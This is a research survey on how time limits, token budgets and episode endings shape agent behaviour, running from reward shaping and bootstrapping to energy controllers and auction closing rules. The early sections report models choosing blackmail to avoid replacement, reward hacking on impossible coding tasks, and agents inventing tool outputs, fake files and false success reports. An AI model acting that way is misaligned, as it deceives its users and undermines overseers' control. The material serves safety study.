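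Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 often wrote notes and summaries for itself, more noticeably near the end of its context window. The model cut its current work short but also seems to have prepared for that work to continue. An agent that gave no weight to what happens after its own run would have no reason to write a good handover, so this behavior fits a shortage of space much better than indifference to the future.

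According to the engineering article, Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the early wrap-up, so the author stopped using context resets. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes the behaviour as gone. Both describe Anthropic's experience with its own agents, and neither gives rates of early wrap-up for the two models on the same tasks.

According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, this later model still occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to hand over the work or trims its own work in very long sessions. This usually happens when the agent software shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic recommends hiding the count where possible, or otherwise telling the model that it has ample context and should continue.

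That advice is in tension with task budgets, which show Fable 5 a countdown so that it can pace itself. Which approach is right depends on what the limit means. A developer who wants to use no more than 100,000 tokens needs the model to know that, but one whose software will compact the conversation and continue gains little by showing the model how full its context window is. False reassurance is risky, because a model that trusts it may still be in the middle of its work when it reaches the real limit.

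### The "desperate" vector

One study looked inside Sonnet 4.5 and found an internal signal that became active as tokens ran down. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each one. They fed the stories back through the model and recorded its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. For each emotion $e$, they averaged the activations across its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions:

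$$v_e = \bar{a}_e - \bar{a}$$

The result is a *vector*, a pattern of activity that sets one emotion apart from the others. The researchers then removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionally neutral text. They obtained the "desperate" vector from stories about desperate characters.

Sofroniew and colleagues checked that the vectors follow the meaning of a text and not just its vocabulary. In one test, a user told the model how much of a painkiller they had taken, and only the number changed between versions of the message. The "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to a dangerous level. The researchers stress that such results don't imply that the model feels anything.

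Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the "desperate" vector became active deep into a coding session, when the model noted how quickly it was using up its token budget. The model only resolved to be efficient, so this example doesn't show that a low budget led to misconduct.

The evidence that the vector can cause misconduct comes from other tasks. In one set of scenarios, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail 22% of the time. In one run, the vector's activity spiked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided to blackmail the executive. To test whether the vector was a cause, the researchers *steered* the model by artificially strengthening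 the pattern while the model was working. Strengthening "desperate" raised the rate of blackmail, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. The version Anthropic released rarely resorted to blackmail.

In the other tasks, the model had to write programs whose requirements could not be met honestly. One program had to add up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure and peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem. Its activity fell once the shortcut passed the tests. Across similar tasks, strengthening the "desperate" vector increased this kind of reward hacking, and strengthening the "calm" vector reduced it.

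In some steered runs, the model cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. Someone looking for signs of panic in the text would have missed these cases. Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors as an early warning.

Together, these results don't show that a low token budget makes a model cheat. The researchers increased cheating by setting the vector's strength themselves, and a falling token count may not activate the vector strongly enough to have the same effect. The vectors also tend to represent whatever emotion is relevant to the current passage, not a lasting state, so the activity in the coding session may have faded once the model moved on to its next action.

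In the missing experiment, researchers would give a model the same impossible programming tasks with either many or few tokens left. If it cheated more with few tokens, they could weaken the "desperate" vector and see whether the difference disappeared. Even then, the result would only show the effect of a token shortage. A model near the end of a session with tokens to spare would have no obvious reason to activate the vector.

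### Hiding a failure

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents report the problem when they run out of a resource or meet a broken tool. The tests took place in simulated apps for email, shopping, payments and other everyday tasks. The researchers turned 257 tasks into 477 variants, each with an added source of pressure, such as a quota on a service, a corrupted file or a notice threatening the agent's future use. Every variant allowed an honest response and had a counterpart without the pressure.

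Nine models worked on the tasks, with up to 60 turns each. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the nine, also served as the judge. It compared what each agent had told the user with what the agent had seen and done up to that point, and gave three verdicts on each run. It did not count a failure as deception if the agent reported it honestly.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked to clean up a Gmail account. It used up its query quota without deleting anything, then told the user that it had deleted all the eligible conversations. GLM 5.3 FlashX ran into login and service errors while trying to return goods to Amazon, and invented tool outputs and return numbers to support its claim of success.

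Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deception. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash deceived users in only a few runs, and the judge found no deception by Claude Opus 5 in any run with a clear verdict. Running out of a resource therefore doesn't force a model to lie. But the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of limits, because quotas were only one of several kinds of pressure.

Task scoring can favour a dishonest agent. In one case, two agents each had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One told the user so. The other wrote its own label file, sent it under the original filename and reported success. It received the higher task-completion score, so training on that score would reward the deception at any point in an episode.

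Models also hide failures when they face neither a quota nor a deadline. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as a broken file reader, a file without the necessary information or a document that didn't exist. They removed explicit pressure from the instructions. Their definition of deception compares the agent's final report $R_f$ with the record of what it did, $\tau$:

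$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

Here $\Phi$ is 1 if the evidence indicates that the agent achieved the goal $g$, and 0 otherwise. The agent is deceptive if its report indicates success but the record shows failure.

When the file reader was broken, GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem in 27.5% of cases and Kimi K2 in 97.5%, with the other models in between. The rates were higher when the file opened but lacked the necessary information. In another set of tasks, the researchers placed a readable file with a similar name next to the unreadable one, and GLM-4.5 used the substitute without saying so in 90% of cases. Some agents that could not download a document wrote a fake one and saved it in its place.

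The task format may explain some of this. Guo and colleagues found that strict output formats made deception much more frequent, and an agent that must answer a multiple-choice question has little room to explain that it couldn't read the file. But a required format doesn't explain why an agent would create a fake document.

These results complicate any test of deception near the end of an episode. An agent normally writes its report last, so false reports will cluster near the end even if the approaching end doesn't affect the agent. A tester could ask for progress reports throughout the run and break the same tool early in some runs and late in others. If the approaching end makes the agent more deceptive, it should hide the late failures more often than the early ones.

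Instructions to be honest have had mixed results. Guo and colleagues found that prompting reduced deception only slightly. Anthropic reports that one instruction nearly eliminated invented progress reports by Fable 5, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The instruction is to check each claim against a tool result from the session and to say plainly what hasn't been verified. Fable 5 is newer than the models Guo and colleagues studied, and the tasks were different, so the wording may not account for all of the improvement. Running the same instruction on both generations of models, with the same broken tools, would show how much of it comes from the prompt.

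## Reward shaping and the value of the final state

A prompt can only work with the preferences a model learned in training, but developers who train an agent themselves can change the reward. The best-known technique for doing this provably leaves the best policy unchanged, so if that policy includes buying a pallet of unneeded paper just before midnight, it still will after the change.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

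Reward shaping means adding rewards during training to help an agent learn faster. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for arriving and nothing before that. It may wander for a long time before it arrives by chance, so its developer adds 0.1 for every metre it moves towards the destination. If there is no penalty for moving away, the robot can now earn more by going back and forth than by arriving.

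*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, introduced a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi$, a function that gives every state a number. When the agent moves from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$, it receives the extra reward

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The robot then pays for moving away roughly what it earned for approaching, so it can't profit by going in circles.

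Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, work out what these rewards add up to in an episode that ends. Over $H$ steps, with the reward at step $t$ weighted by $\gamma^{t-1}$, the extra rewards are

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_3) - \gamma\Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots + \big[\gamma^H\Phi(s_{H+1}) - \gamma^{H-1}\Phi(s_H)\big]$$

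Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If $G$ is the original return, the shaped return is

$$G' = G + \gamma^H\,\Phi(s_{H+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

The middle term can change the best policy because the agent can influence the state it ends in, while the last term doesn't because the agent can't change its starting state. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the middle term to zero, so the problem arises only when episodes end.

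Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proposed setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends in, while states the agent passes through earlier keep their usual potential. Shaping then changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_1)$, so the best policy stays the same.

Values other than zero can also work. In the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) gives a more general requirement, that the final term must not depend on the agent's actions. If all episodes have the same length, any constant meets it. But if the agent can end an episode early, a constant of 10 with a discount factor of 0.99 adds 9.0 to the return after 10 steps and only 3.7 after 100, so the agent gains by stopping sooner. Zero is safe in both cases. Bahrpeyma adds that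 if the agent learns its own potential, developers have to impose the condition explicitly, because learning may not produce it.

Setting every final potential to zero can reward an agent for failing, but this is harmless if the agent looks far enough ahead. *Reward Machines* (2020) gives an example in which an agent has to fetch coffee without breaking any decorations, with a discount factor of 0.9. Breaking a decoration ends the episode, and doing so before getting the coffee earns a shaping reward of 0.9. Doing nothing earns 0.09 per step, which also adds up to 0.9 over an endless episode after discounting. The shaping rewards total 0.9 whatever the agent does, so only the original reward distinguishes breaking a decoration from delivering the coffee.

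### Why the dumping survives

The budget example, with one unit and three projects worth 4 or 0.2 each, shows how the zero condition affects an end-of-horizon distortion. Suppose the designer wants the agent to be less wasteful and sets the potential equal to the number of units in hand, without discounting. Spending the unit now gives the agent a shaping reward of -1, which seems to discourage spending.

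At the last step, buying the poor project earns 0.2 - 1 = -0.8. Refusing it earns 0 - 1 = -1, because the final potential is zero even if the agent still has its unit. The agent therefore buys the poor project, by the same margin of 0.2 as before.

Any shaping that is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged will also preserve an end-of-episode distortion that is part of that policy. Making the potential depend on the time left doesn't help, because the shaping terms still cancel.

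Shaping could even make a distortion more common, since it helps agents find the best policy. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid the most informative potential possible, the true value of each state. The agent learned the route quickly when its initial value estimates were 0, but didn't settle on a good policy within 100,000 steps when they were 1 or -1, although the best policy was the same in each case. An agent that hasn't yet found a profitable last-minute move, like Gross's bridge agent, might find it sooner with a well-chosen potential.

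The designer has to break Grześ's condition to remove the distortion. If the final potential stays at 1 for an agent that still has its unit, the agent loses nothing by refusing the poor project and 0.8 by buying it, so it refuses. The final term in the shaped return is then a terminal value, and the shaping rewards along the way affect only when the agent receives it.

A designer can use a non-zero final potential to speed up learning without wanting a different policy. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) uses one this way. With a zero final potential, every episode that fails to reach the goal has the same return, so an agent that came close gets no more credit than one that went the wrong way. The method trains two learners on the same experience. One receives the shaped reward and chooses what to try, while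 the other receives only the original reward and supplies the final policy. The second learner would learn to dump leftover money if the original reward favoured it.

Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that a non-zero final potential is also harmless if episodes are long enough. The length required depends on the gap between the best policy and the second best. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards and potentials between 0 and 1, and a gap of 0.1, their formula gives about 690 steps. Seen from the first step, discounting over that length reduces the final potential to a thousandth of its size. A terminal value can still matter in a long episode, because on the last step it is discounted only once. An agent that knows which step it is on then has to weigh almost all of that value against one more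 purchase.

### What a leftover unit should be worth

If a leftover unit is worth 1 to the owner and the objective counts it at 1, the agent should now accept only projects worth more than 1 at step 3. An agent that reaches step 3 with its unit can expect the average of 4 and 1, which is 2.5, so 2.5 is the new threshold at step 2. An agent that reaches step 2 with its unit can expect the average of 4 and 2.5, which is 3.25, so 3.25 is the new threshold at step 1. The table compares these thresholds with those for other terminal values. Its last column gives the expected value to the owner, always counting a leftover unit at its real worth of 1.

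| Terminal value of a unit | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05 | 2.1 | 0 | 3.525 |
| 1 | 3.25 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.625 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The correct terminal value gains the owner 0.1 per episode, because in one episode out of eight the agent keeps a unit worth 1 instead of buying a project worth 0.2. With a terminal value of 5, the agent never spends anything, since even the good project is worth only 4. The owner then loses 2.625, far more than from the original distortion.

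In this example any terminal value between 0.2 and 4 produces the right behaviour, because no project is worth an amount in between. Mistakes matter more if the offers vary. Suppose the agent's last offer could be worth anything from 0 to 4 with equal probability. If the objective counts a leftover unit at $v$ when it is really worth 1, the owner loses on average

$$\frac{(v-1)^2}{8}$$

A terminal value of 2 then causes exactly as much loss as having none, and a terminal value of 3 causes four times as much. A designer who is very unsure what leftovers are worth should therefore choose a cautious estimate over a generous one.

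An error in the terminal value also affects late decisions more than early ones. In the three-step example, raising the terminal value from 1 to 2 raises the threshold by 1 at step 3, by 0.5 at step 2 and by 0.25 at step 1. The effect halves with each step back because each later step has a 50% chance of offering a good project that uses up the unit.

If the unit carries over, as it does for public agencies that may keep unspent money, the designer can calculate its value from the next episode. Suppose the next episode is identical, the agent receives a new unit, and everything left after that expires. The agent can expect 3.525 with one unit and 5.625 with two, so a carried-over unit is worth 2.1. A second carried-over unit would add only 0.675, because the agent would then have enough to buy every project it saw. Valuing all leftover units equally would therefore make the agent hoard them.

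The terminal value also has to cover everything the agent can exchange for the resource. Counting only cash encourages an agent to run down its stock, as in the second version of Vending-Bench. But if stock counts at its catalogue price, an agent that can buy it at a 20% discount can turn its last $300 into $375 of scored stock just before midnight, whether or not anyone needs it.

A terminal value is hard to assign to things that don't show up in the final state. If a false sales entry looks exactly like a real sale, the scoring program will credit both. A terminal value can make an agent look after money and equipment, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid a lie that nobody will discover before the episode ends.

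### Bootstrapping at a time limit

A designer who doesn't know what the final state is worth may be able to let the agent estimate it. Many reinforcement learning agents already estimate the future value of every state they visit, and use bootstrapping to improve the estimates. After a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, the agent moves its estimate for $s$ towards a target $y$. Pardo and colleagues proposed the following target for tasks that continue after the time limit:

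$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself has ended} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{V}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{V}(s')$ is the agent's estimate of the value of the next state. This method, called partial-episode bootstrapping, corrects the common mistake of using the first line whenever an episode stops.

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for as long as it stays upright, with a discount factor of 0.99. If it never falls, its discounted future reward is always 100. A developer stops each training episode after 200 steps and treats that as the end of the task, so the target for the last step is 1 instead of 100. If the robot can't tell one step from another, its value estimate settles at about 67, because one update in 200 leaves out all future reward.

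The same rule would remove the incentive to jump in Pardo and colleagues' trap, where jumping gives a reward of 1 and every later step in the trap gives -1. With bootstrapping, an agent that has spent time in the trap learns to value being there at -100, so jumping on the last step has a target of 1 - 99 = -98.

The Hopper robot that kept hopping for a million steps, or about two hours, had trained in episodes of only 200 steps. In a fuller comparison on Hopper and a two-legged walker, Pardo and colleagues trained agents in 300-step episodes and tested them for up to a million steps. The agents with bootstrapping did significantly better than standard ones. In another task, an agent with bootstrapping pushed a cube to one target after another. It trained in 50-step episodes, usually just long enough to reach one target, and in 1,000-step tests it reached far more targets than an agent without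 bootstrapping.

Bootstrapping changed what the agent aimed for in their grid world, where episodes last three steps and the goals are worth 50 and 20. The agent learned to head for the 50 from anywhere, even from cells too far away to reach it in three steps. That would be a mistake if the task ended after three steps, but it is correct if the agent can keep walking.

These results are good evidence that agents can learn long-term behaviour from short episodes, but less direct evidence that bootstrapping stops agents from behaving differently near the time limit. The robot that dived before the limit could see the time, while neither group of robots in the bootstrapping comparison could. In theory, bootstrapping would stop a robot with a clock from diving, because a fall ends the task for good, while a robot still upright at the limit would get credit for the rewards it could expect afterwards.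 Training a robot with both a clock and bootstrapping would test this.

Bootstrapping at the end of an episode is wrong when the task really ends there. If a voucher expires at midnight for the company as well as for the agent, estimating its value from earlier in the day would make the agent save something worthless. When the task continues, the agent has to evaluate the state that actually comes next. If the company cancels unspent money and issues a new $1,000 in the morning, the agent should evaluate its position that morning, which is the same whether it finished the day with $300 or nothing.

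Developers also need to be careful how they record a stop that the agent caused. If an overseer halts an agent for breaking a rule and the developer records this as a truncation, bootstrapping credits the agent with the reward it was expected to earn had it continued, so the stop doesn't lower its estimated return.

When a training episode with reward shaping stops at a step limit, the right potential for the final state depends on whether the agent bootstraps. Müller and Kudenko say that the potential must be zero even in this case, because the next step, which would have subtracted it again, never comes. This is right if the agent counts no rewards after the limit. But an agent that bootstraps adds an estimate of its future shaped rewards, which already includes the subtraction. Setting the potential to zero as well would undervalue the final state by $\gamma\Phi(s')$, so the potential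 should keep its ordinary value.

### How a wrong estimate spreads

Pardo and colleagues note that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions. With a discount factor of 0.99, if the estimate for the final state is 10 too high, the target for the step before is 9.9 too high, and the error shrinks by 1% with each further step back. An agent that follows the same path every time would still overvalue its position by about 3.7 a hundred steps before the final state.

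Experience normally corrects such errors, but the agent gets little experience of what happens after the limit. An agent improves its estimate for a state by leaving that state and seeing what follows. If every episode starts in the same place and the agent reaches some distant state only on the last step, it never leaves that state. With a simple table of values, the estimate stays at its initial number. If that number is zero, the agent behaves as though the task had ended there. If it is high, the agent keeps returning to a state whose value it has never tested. A neural network estimates the value from similar states, which may be more or less accurate than the initial number in a table. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from many different states, so that the agent sees what follows most of them.

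Handling time limits correctly can also make training more stable. Many algorithms store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. As an agent improves, it reaches the time limit in different places, so old records of where episodes stopped become misleading if the agent treats each timeout as the end of the task. In a grid task with a 200-step limit, Pardo and colleagues found that without bootstrapping, performance fell quickly as they enlarged the store of past experience. With bootstrapping, the agent learned much faster and the size of the store made almost no difference.

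That grid task has a fixed goal and a penalty for every step, so the agent has nothing to use up before the episode ends and no late gamble to take. It learned better because the change removed contradictory updates. Such a change can therefore improve learning even when there was no distortion to correct.

### Energy stores that empty at the end of a plan

Control engineers met the same problem in systems that don't learn at all. A common type of controller plans a fixed time ahead, carries out the first step of the plan, and then makes a new plan from the resulting state. Its total cost over a plan of $N$ steps is

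$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k, u_k) + J_f(x_N)$$

where $\ell$ is the cost of each step, $x_k$ the state, $u_k$ the controller's action and $J_f$ the cost assigned to the final state. If $J_f$ is zero, energy left in a battery at the end of the plan is worth nothing, so the controller plans to sell it. Schmidt's penalty on the final storage level addressed this problem.

Azzam, Schwenkel and colleagues (2026) measured how much the final condition matters on a simulated university campus with a battery, a heat store, solar panels, a heat pump and a gas-fired plant that produces both heat and electricity. They first calculated the cheapest eight-day schedule that returned the campus to its starting state. They then penalized the controller if the final state of a plan differed from this reference schedule. They tested 14 planning lengths and 8 penalty sizes in three-day simulations. The table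 shows how much the average cost exceeded that of the reference schedule.

| Planning length | No final condition | Sufficient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 23.5% | 0.39% to 1.02% |
| 72 hours | 0.09% | 0.39% to 1.02% |

The right-hand column gives the range over all 14 planning lengths. A good final condition therefore worked almost as well as planning about 200 times further ahead. It also saved computing time. With the penalty in place, making one plan took an average of 0.28 seconds for a 6-hour horizon and 3.4 seconds for a 72-hour one.

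The high cost of short plans shows that frequent replanning isn't enough to prevent the distortion. The battery would take more than 17 hours to discharge at full power, but each plan covers only 20 minutes and treats any energy left at the end as worthless. Selling is therefore attractive whenever the price covers the wear on the battery. The controller carries out the first five minutes of the plan, then makes a new one that values leftover energy the same way.

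Azzam and colleagues caution that the change in cost when the penalty takes effect largely reflects stored energy, which the controller preserves with the penalty and uses up without it, so they don't interpret the change as a real economic gain or loss. But stored energy doesn't easily explain why the shortest plans had the largest bills, because emptying a store would normally make a three-day bill look smaller. The simulations also gave the controller perfect forecasts and a perfect model of the campus. With poor forecasts, the reference could be a bad target.

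No penalty stopped the heat store from filling up over time, even though every plan ended at the right level. Keeping heat in the store cost almost nothing, so each plan left the discharge needed to meet the final condition until its last steps. The controller carried out only the first step of each plan before planning again, so the discharge never happened. Developers of AI agents could see something similar if an agent repeatedly revises a plan that leaves the cleanup until last.

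A badly chosen final condition can be worse than none. In *How long is long enough?*, Prat, Lusby and colleagues (2024) simulated four energy stores that bought and sold electricity at Danish prices for three months. One common approach plans a single day and forces the store to end it at its starting level, here half full. Another plans two days ahead with no final condition and carries out only the first day's plan. The table shows how much profit each approach lost compared with a planning horizon long enough to make the first day's decisions optimal.

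| Store | Return to starting level | Two-day plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16% | 0.1% |
| Fast, inefficient | 41% | 6% |
| Slow | 36% | 10% |
| Slow, leaking | 127% | 49% |

The leaking store lost 1% of its energy every hour, or about a fifth per day. It was best kept nearly empty, but the final condition kept bringing it back to half full, and it lost money overall. The approach without a final condition also planned a day further ahead, so the comparison doesn't isolate the condition's effect. Still, the condition clearly did damage where the level it required was furthest from the best one. Azzam and colleagues' final state worked much better, probably because they calculated it from a good long-run schedule.

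Prat and colleagues also give a test for whether the final state affects the current decision. They make the plan twice, once with the store as empty as possible at the end and once with it as full as possible. If both plans leave the store at the same level after the first day, no other final condition could improve the first day's decisions. For the four stores, the horizon needed to pass this test varied from day to day and reached 410 hours. It depended on the order of the prices as well as their size. In one case, shuffling the later prices changed it from 36 hours to 91.

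The designer could apply the test to the agent with one unit of budget by comparing terminal values of 0 and 3. At step 1, the agent accepts the good project and refuses the poor one under both values. At step 3, the two values lead to different decisions about the poor project. The designer therefore needs to know what a leftover unit is worth for the decision at step 3, but not for the one at step 1.

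### Answers cut off at a length limit

The difference between an ending and a truncation also matters when developers train language models to reason. For example, the model writes an answer to a mathematics problem, and a program rewards it if the final result is right. To save computation, developers stop any answer that reaches a maximum length. A stopped answer usually contains no final result, so the program marks it wrong even if the reasoning was sound and nearly complete.

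*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes two ways to reduce the resulting noise. The first, overlong filtering, leaves truncated answers out of the training update. The second is a gradual penalty for long answers. With $L$ for the length in tokens, the penalty added to the reward is

$$\begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } L \le 16{,}384 \\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - L}{4{,}096} & \text{if } 16{,}384 < L \le 20{,}480 \\[4pt] -1 & \text{if } L > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

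The researchers added their techniques one at a time to a model with 32 billion parameters. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, filtering raised the model's accuracy from 30% to 36%. The gradual penalty later raised it from 38% to 41%.

Filtering differs from bootstrapping. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to each question. The algorithm makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. A filtered answer has neither effect, much as if it had scored exactly the average. Bootstrapping would estimate how likely that answer was to turn out right, but the algorithm trains no value estimator that could do this.

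Filtering treats every truncated answer as average, which may create a new incentive to ramble on hard questions. A wrong answer scores below average, so a model that is probably wrong does better if it keeps writing until the limit. However, the rise in accuracy suggests that this wasn't a serious problem in DAPO's training.

Later work has found that filtering helps only in some settings. *DeepCoder* (2025), a project to train an open programming model, filtered truncated answers while training with limits of up to 32,000 tokens. The finished model did even better with a limit of 64,000. Like the Hopper robot, it could use more time than it had in training. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, found that filtering helped with short and medium-length reasoning but did little for very long reasoning. This makes sense if an answer that reaches a high limit is more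 often stuck than about to succeed.

The gradual penalty changes the model's incentive only near the limit. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one -1, a difference of 2. Between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens, each additional 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by about 0.24, so the model should write them only if they raise its chance of being right by more than 12 percentage points. Below 16,384 tokens, length doesn't affect the reward. An answer padded to 16,000 tokens scores the same as one finished at 6,000, so the unused part of the allowance is still an expiring surplus.

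To give unused tokens a value, developers would have to penalize every token the model writes. With a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, the model should write another 1,000 only if they raise its chance of being right by more than half a percentage point. As with any terminal value, developers could set the penalty too high, and the model would then stop checking answers that needed checking.

Whether a truncated answer should count as wrong depends on how people will use the model. If the limit exists only to save computation during training, marking the answer wrong teaches the model to hurry unnecessarily. If users will face the same limit, an unfinished answer may be useless to them, and the model should learn to finish in time.

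## Uncertain endings, other safeguards and how to test them

A terminal value can't discourage a lie that doesn't change how the final state looks. A developer can instead make the end of the episode unpredictable, so that the agent never knows it is on the last step.

### A constant chance of ending

If an episode continues after each step with probability $\delta$, whatever the agent does, the agent reaches the step $k$ steps ahead with probability $\delta^k$. Its expected total reward is therefore

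$$r_t + \delta\,r_{t+1} + \delta^2\,r_{t+2} + \dots$$

which is the return of an agent that discounts future rewards by $\delta$ in a task that never ends. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) accordingly interprets the discount factor as the chance that the episode continues for another step. With a 95% chance of continuing, the agent can expect 19 more steps after the current one, whether it is on step 2 or step 200. It has no reason to change its policy as time passes.

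*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that the equivalence may fail if the agent's actions affect when the episode ends. The equivalence also requires the agent to know the termination rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows that uncertainty about a constant rate produces hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of future rewards falls quickly at first and then more slowly. An agent that has already survived 50 steps has evidence that the rate is low, so it should become more patient as the run goes on. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) found that people play differently under random endings than under other ways of creating the same discount rate.

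### When cooperation can last

Let $T$, $R$ and $P$ again be the prisoner's dilemma payoffs for defecting alone, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Against a partner who never forgives, a player who always cooperates earns $R/(1-\delta)$ on average. A player who defects now earns $T$ once and $P$ in every later round, or $T + \delta P/(1-\delta)$. Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

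With the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 that Payne and Alloui-Cros used, cooperation is possible only if the chance of continuing is at least $(5-3)/(5-1)$, or one half. Even then it is not guaranteed, because two players who always defect also have no reason to change.

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) tested this condition on 390 students, using two versions of the game. The payoffs were 100, 65 and 35 in the first version and 100, 75 and 45 in the second, so the condition required a continuation probability of at least 0.54 in the first and 0.45 in the second. When the actual probability was 0.5, both players cooperated in 3.2% of rounds in the first version and 18.8% in the second.

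Dal Bó also compared random endings with fixed ones of the same expected length. Some students played exactly four rounds, while others rolled a four-sided die after each round and had a three-in-four chance of continuing. In the first round, 34.6% cooperated in the fixed games and 46.2% in the random ones. By the fourth round, the rates were 10.6% and 34.6%. Some other experiments on people have found no such gap in average cooperation.

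*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) repeated the design with six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Like people, the models cooperated more when further rounds were possible, but they adapted less than people did to changes in the game.

### Random lengths with a known maximum

Many practical limits are random but have a maximum. A developer might draw the length of each run from a range, and an agent that counts its steps can detect when it has reached the maximum. If the length is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 15 steps, the chance that the current step is the last rises from 9% at step 5 to 50% at step 14 and 100% at step 15. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) gives the general rule that the agent should weight each step's reward by the probability of reaching that step.

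The supplier's agent, which earns 3 for an honest order, 5 for a dishonest one and 1 per order once the customer has noticed, shows how much this matters. If the customer notices a dishonest order with probability $q$ and the ending is completely random, honesty is the best policy when

$$\delta \ge \frac{1}{1+q}$$

If the customer notices cheating a quarter of the time, $\delta$ must be at least 0.8. The table shows what the agent should do for different ways of ending the relationship. The last column takes into account that the agent can no longer cheat once the customer notices.

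| Number of orders | Orders on which the agent cheats | Average number of dishonest orders |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | 8 to 10 | 2.3 |
| 5 to 15, all equally likely | 10 to 15 | 1.3 |
| 10% chance of ending after each order | None | 0 |
| Exactly 4 | 2 to 4 | 2.3 |
| 25% chance of ending after each order | All | 2.3 |

In the top three rows, episodes average 10 orders, and a random ending helps, especially one with no maximum. In the bottom two rows, episodes average 4 orders, and a random ending only moves the cheating forward to the first order. Random endings therefore protect against late misconduct only if the expected number of remaining orders is large enough that the agent has something to lose by cheating.

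### Leftover money still expires

Leftover money is still worth nothing when the ending is random. The earlier agent had one unit of budget and projects worth 4 or 0.2. If its episode has a one-in-three chance of ending after each step, the episode still lasts three steps on average, but the agent's threshold is now 2 at every step, so it never buys the project worth 0.2.

However, the agent now finishes a quarter of its episodes with the unit unspent, and its expected reward falls from 3.525 to 3. Even if a leftover unit is worth 1 to the owner, the owner gets only 3.25, compared with 3.525 when the agent bought poor projects at a fixed last step. The owner does worse here mainly because a third of the episodes end after a single step.

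A large surplus also causes loose spending, whether or not the agent knows when the episode will end. With five units, the agent in this example should buy even a poor project worth 0.2, because saving the fifth unit would add only 0.15 to its expected reward. With four or fewer, it should refuse poor projects again. Giving leftover units a terminal value equal to their real worth of 1 would stop it from buying the poor project.

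### What auctions show about closing rules

Online auctions provide field evidence on how closing rules affect late behaviour. Bidders bid late to leave rivals no time to respond, which is related to why agents might misbehave late, although late bidding isn't itself misconduct. *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (Roth and Ockenfels, 2002) compared 240 eBay auctions, which ended at a fixed time, with 240 Amazon auctions, which continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid. Bidders placed bids in the last minute of 89 eBay auctions but only one Amazon auction. More experienced bidders tended to bid later on eBay and earlier on Amazon, which suggests they were learning to respond to the rules.

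The two sites also attracted different buyers and sellers, so in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005) randomly assigned people to closing rules. At first, about 40% of bidders bid late under every rule. By the 18th auction, about 80% bid late with a fixed close, 50% with a fixed close and a one-in-five risk that a late bid would fail, and 10% with automatic extensions. The risk of failure therefore reduced late bidding much less than extensions that gave others time to respond.

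A developer could copy the extension rule by adding ten steps to a run whenever the agent makes a large purchase or deletes data near the end, so that some of the consequences fall inside the episode. But an agent short of time could make a purchase to get the extra steps, so the extension should allow only checks and corrections.

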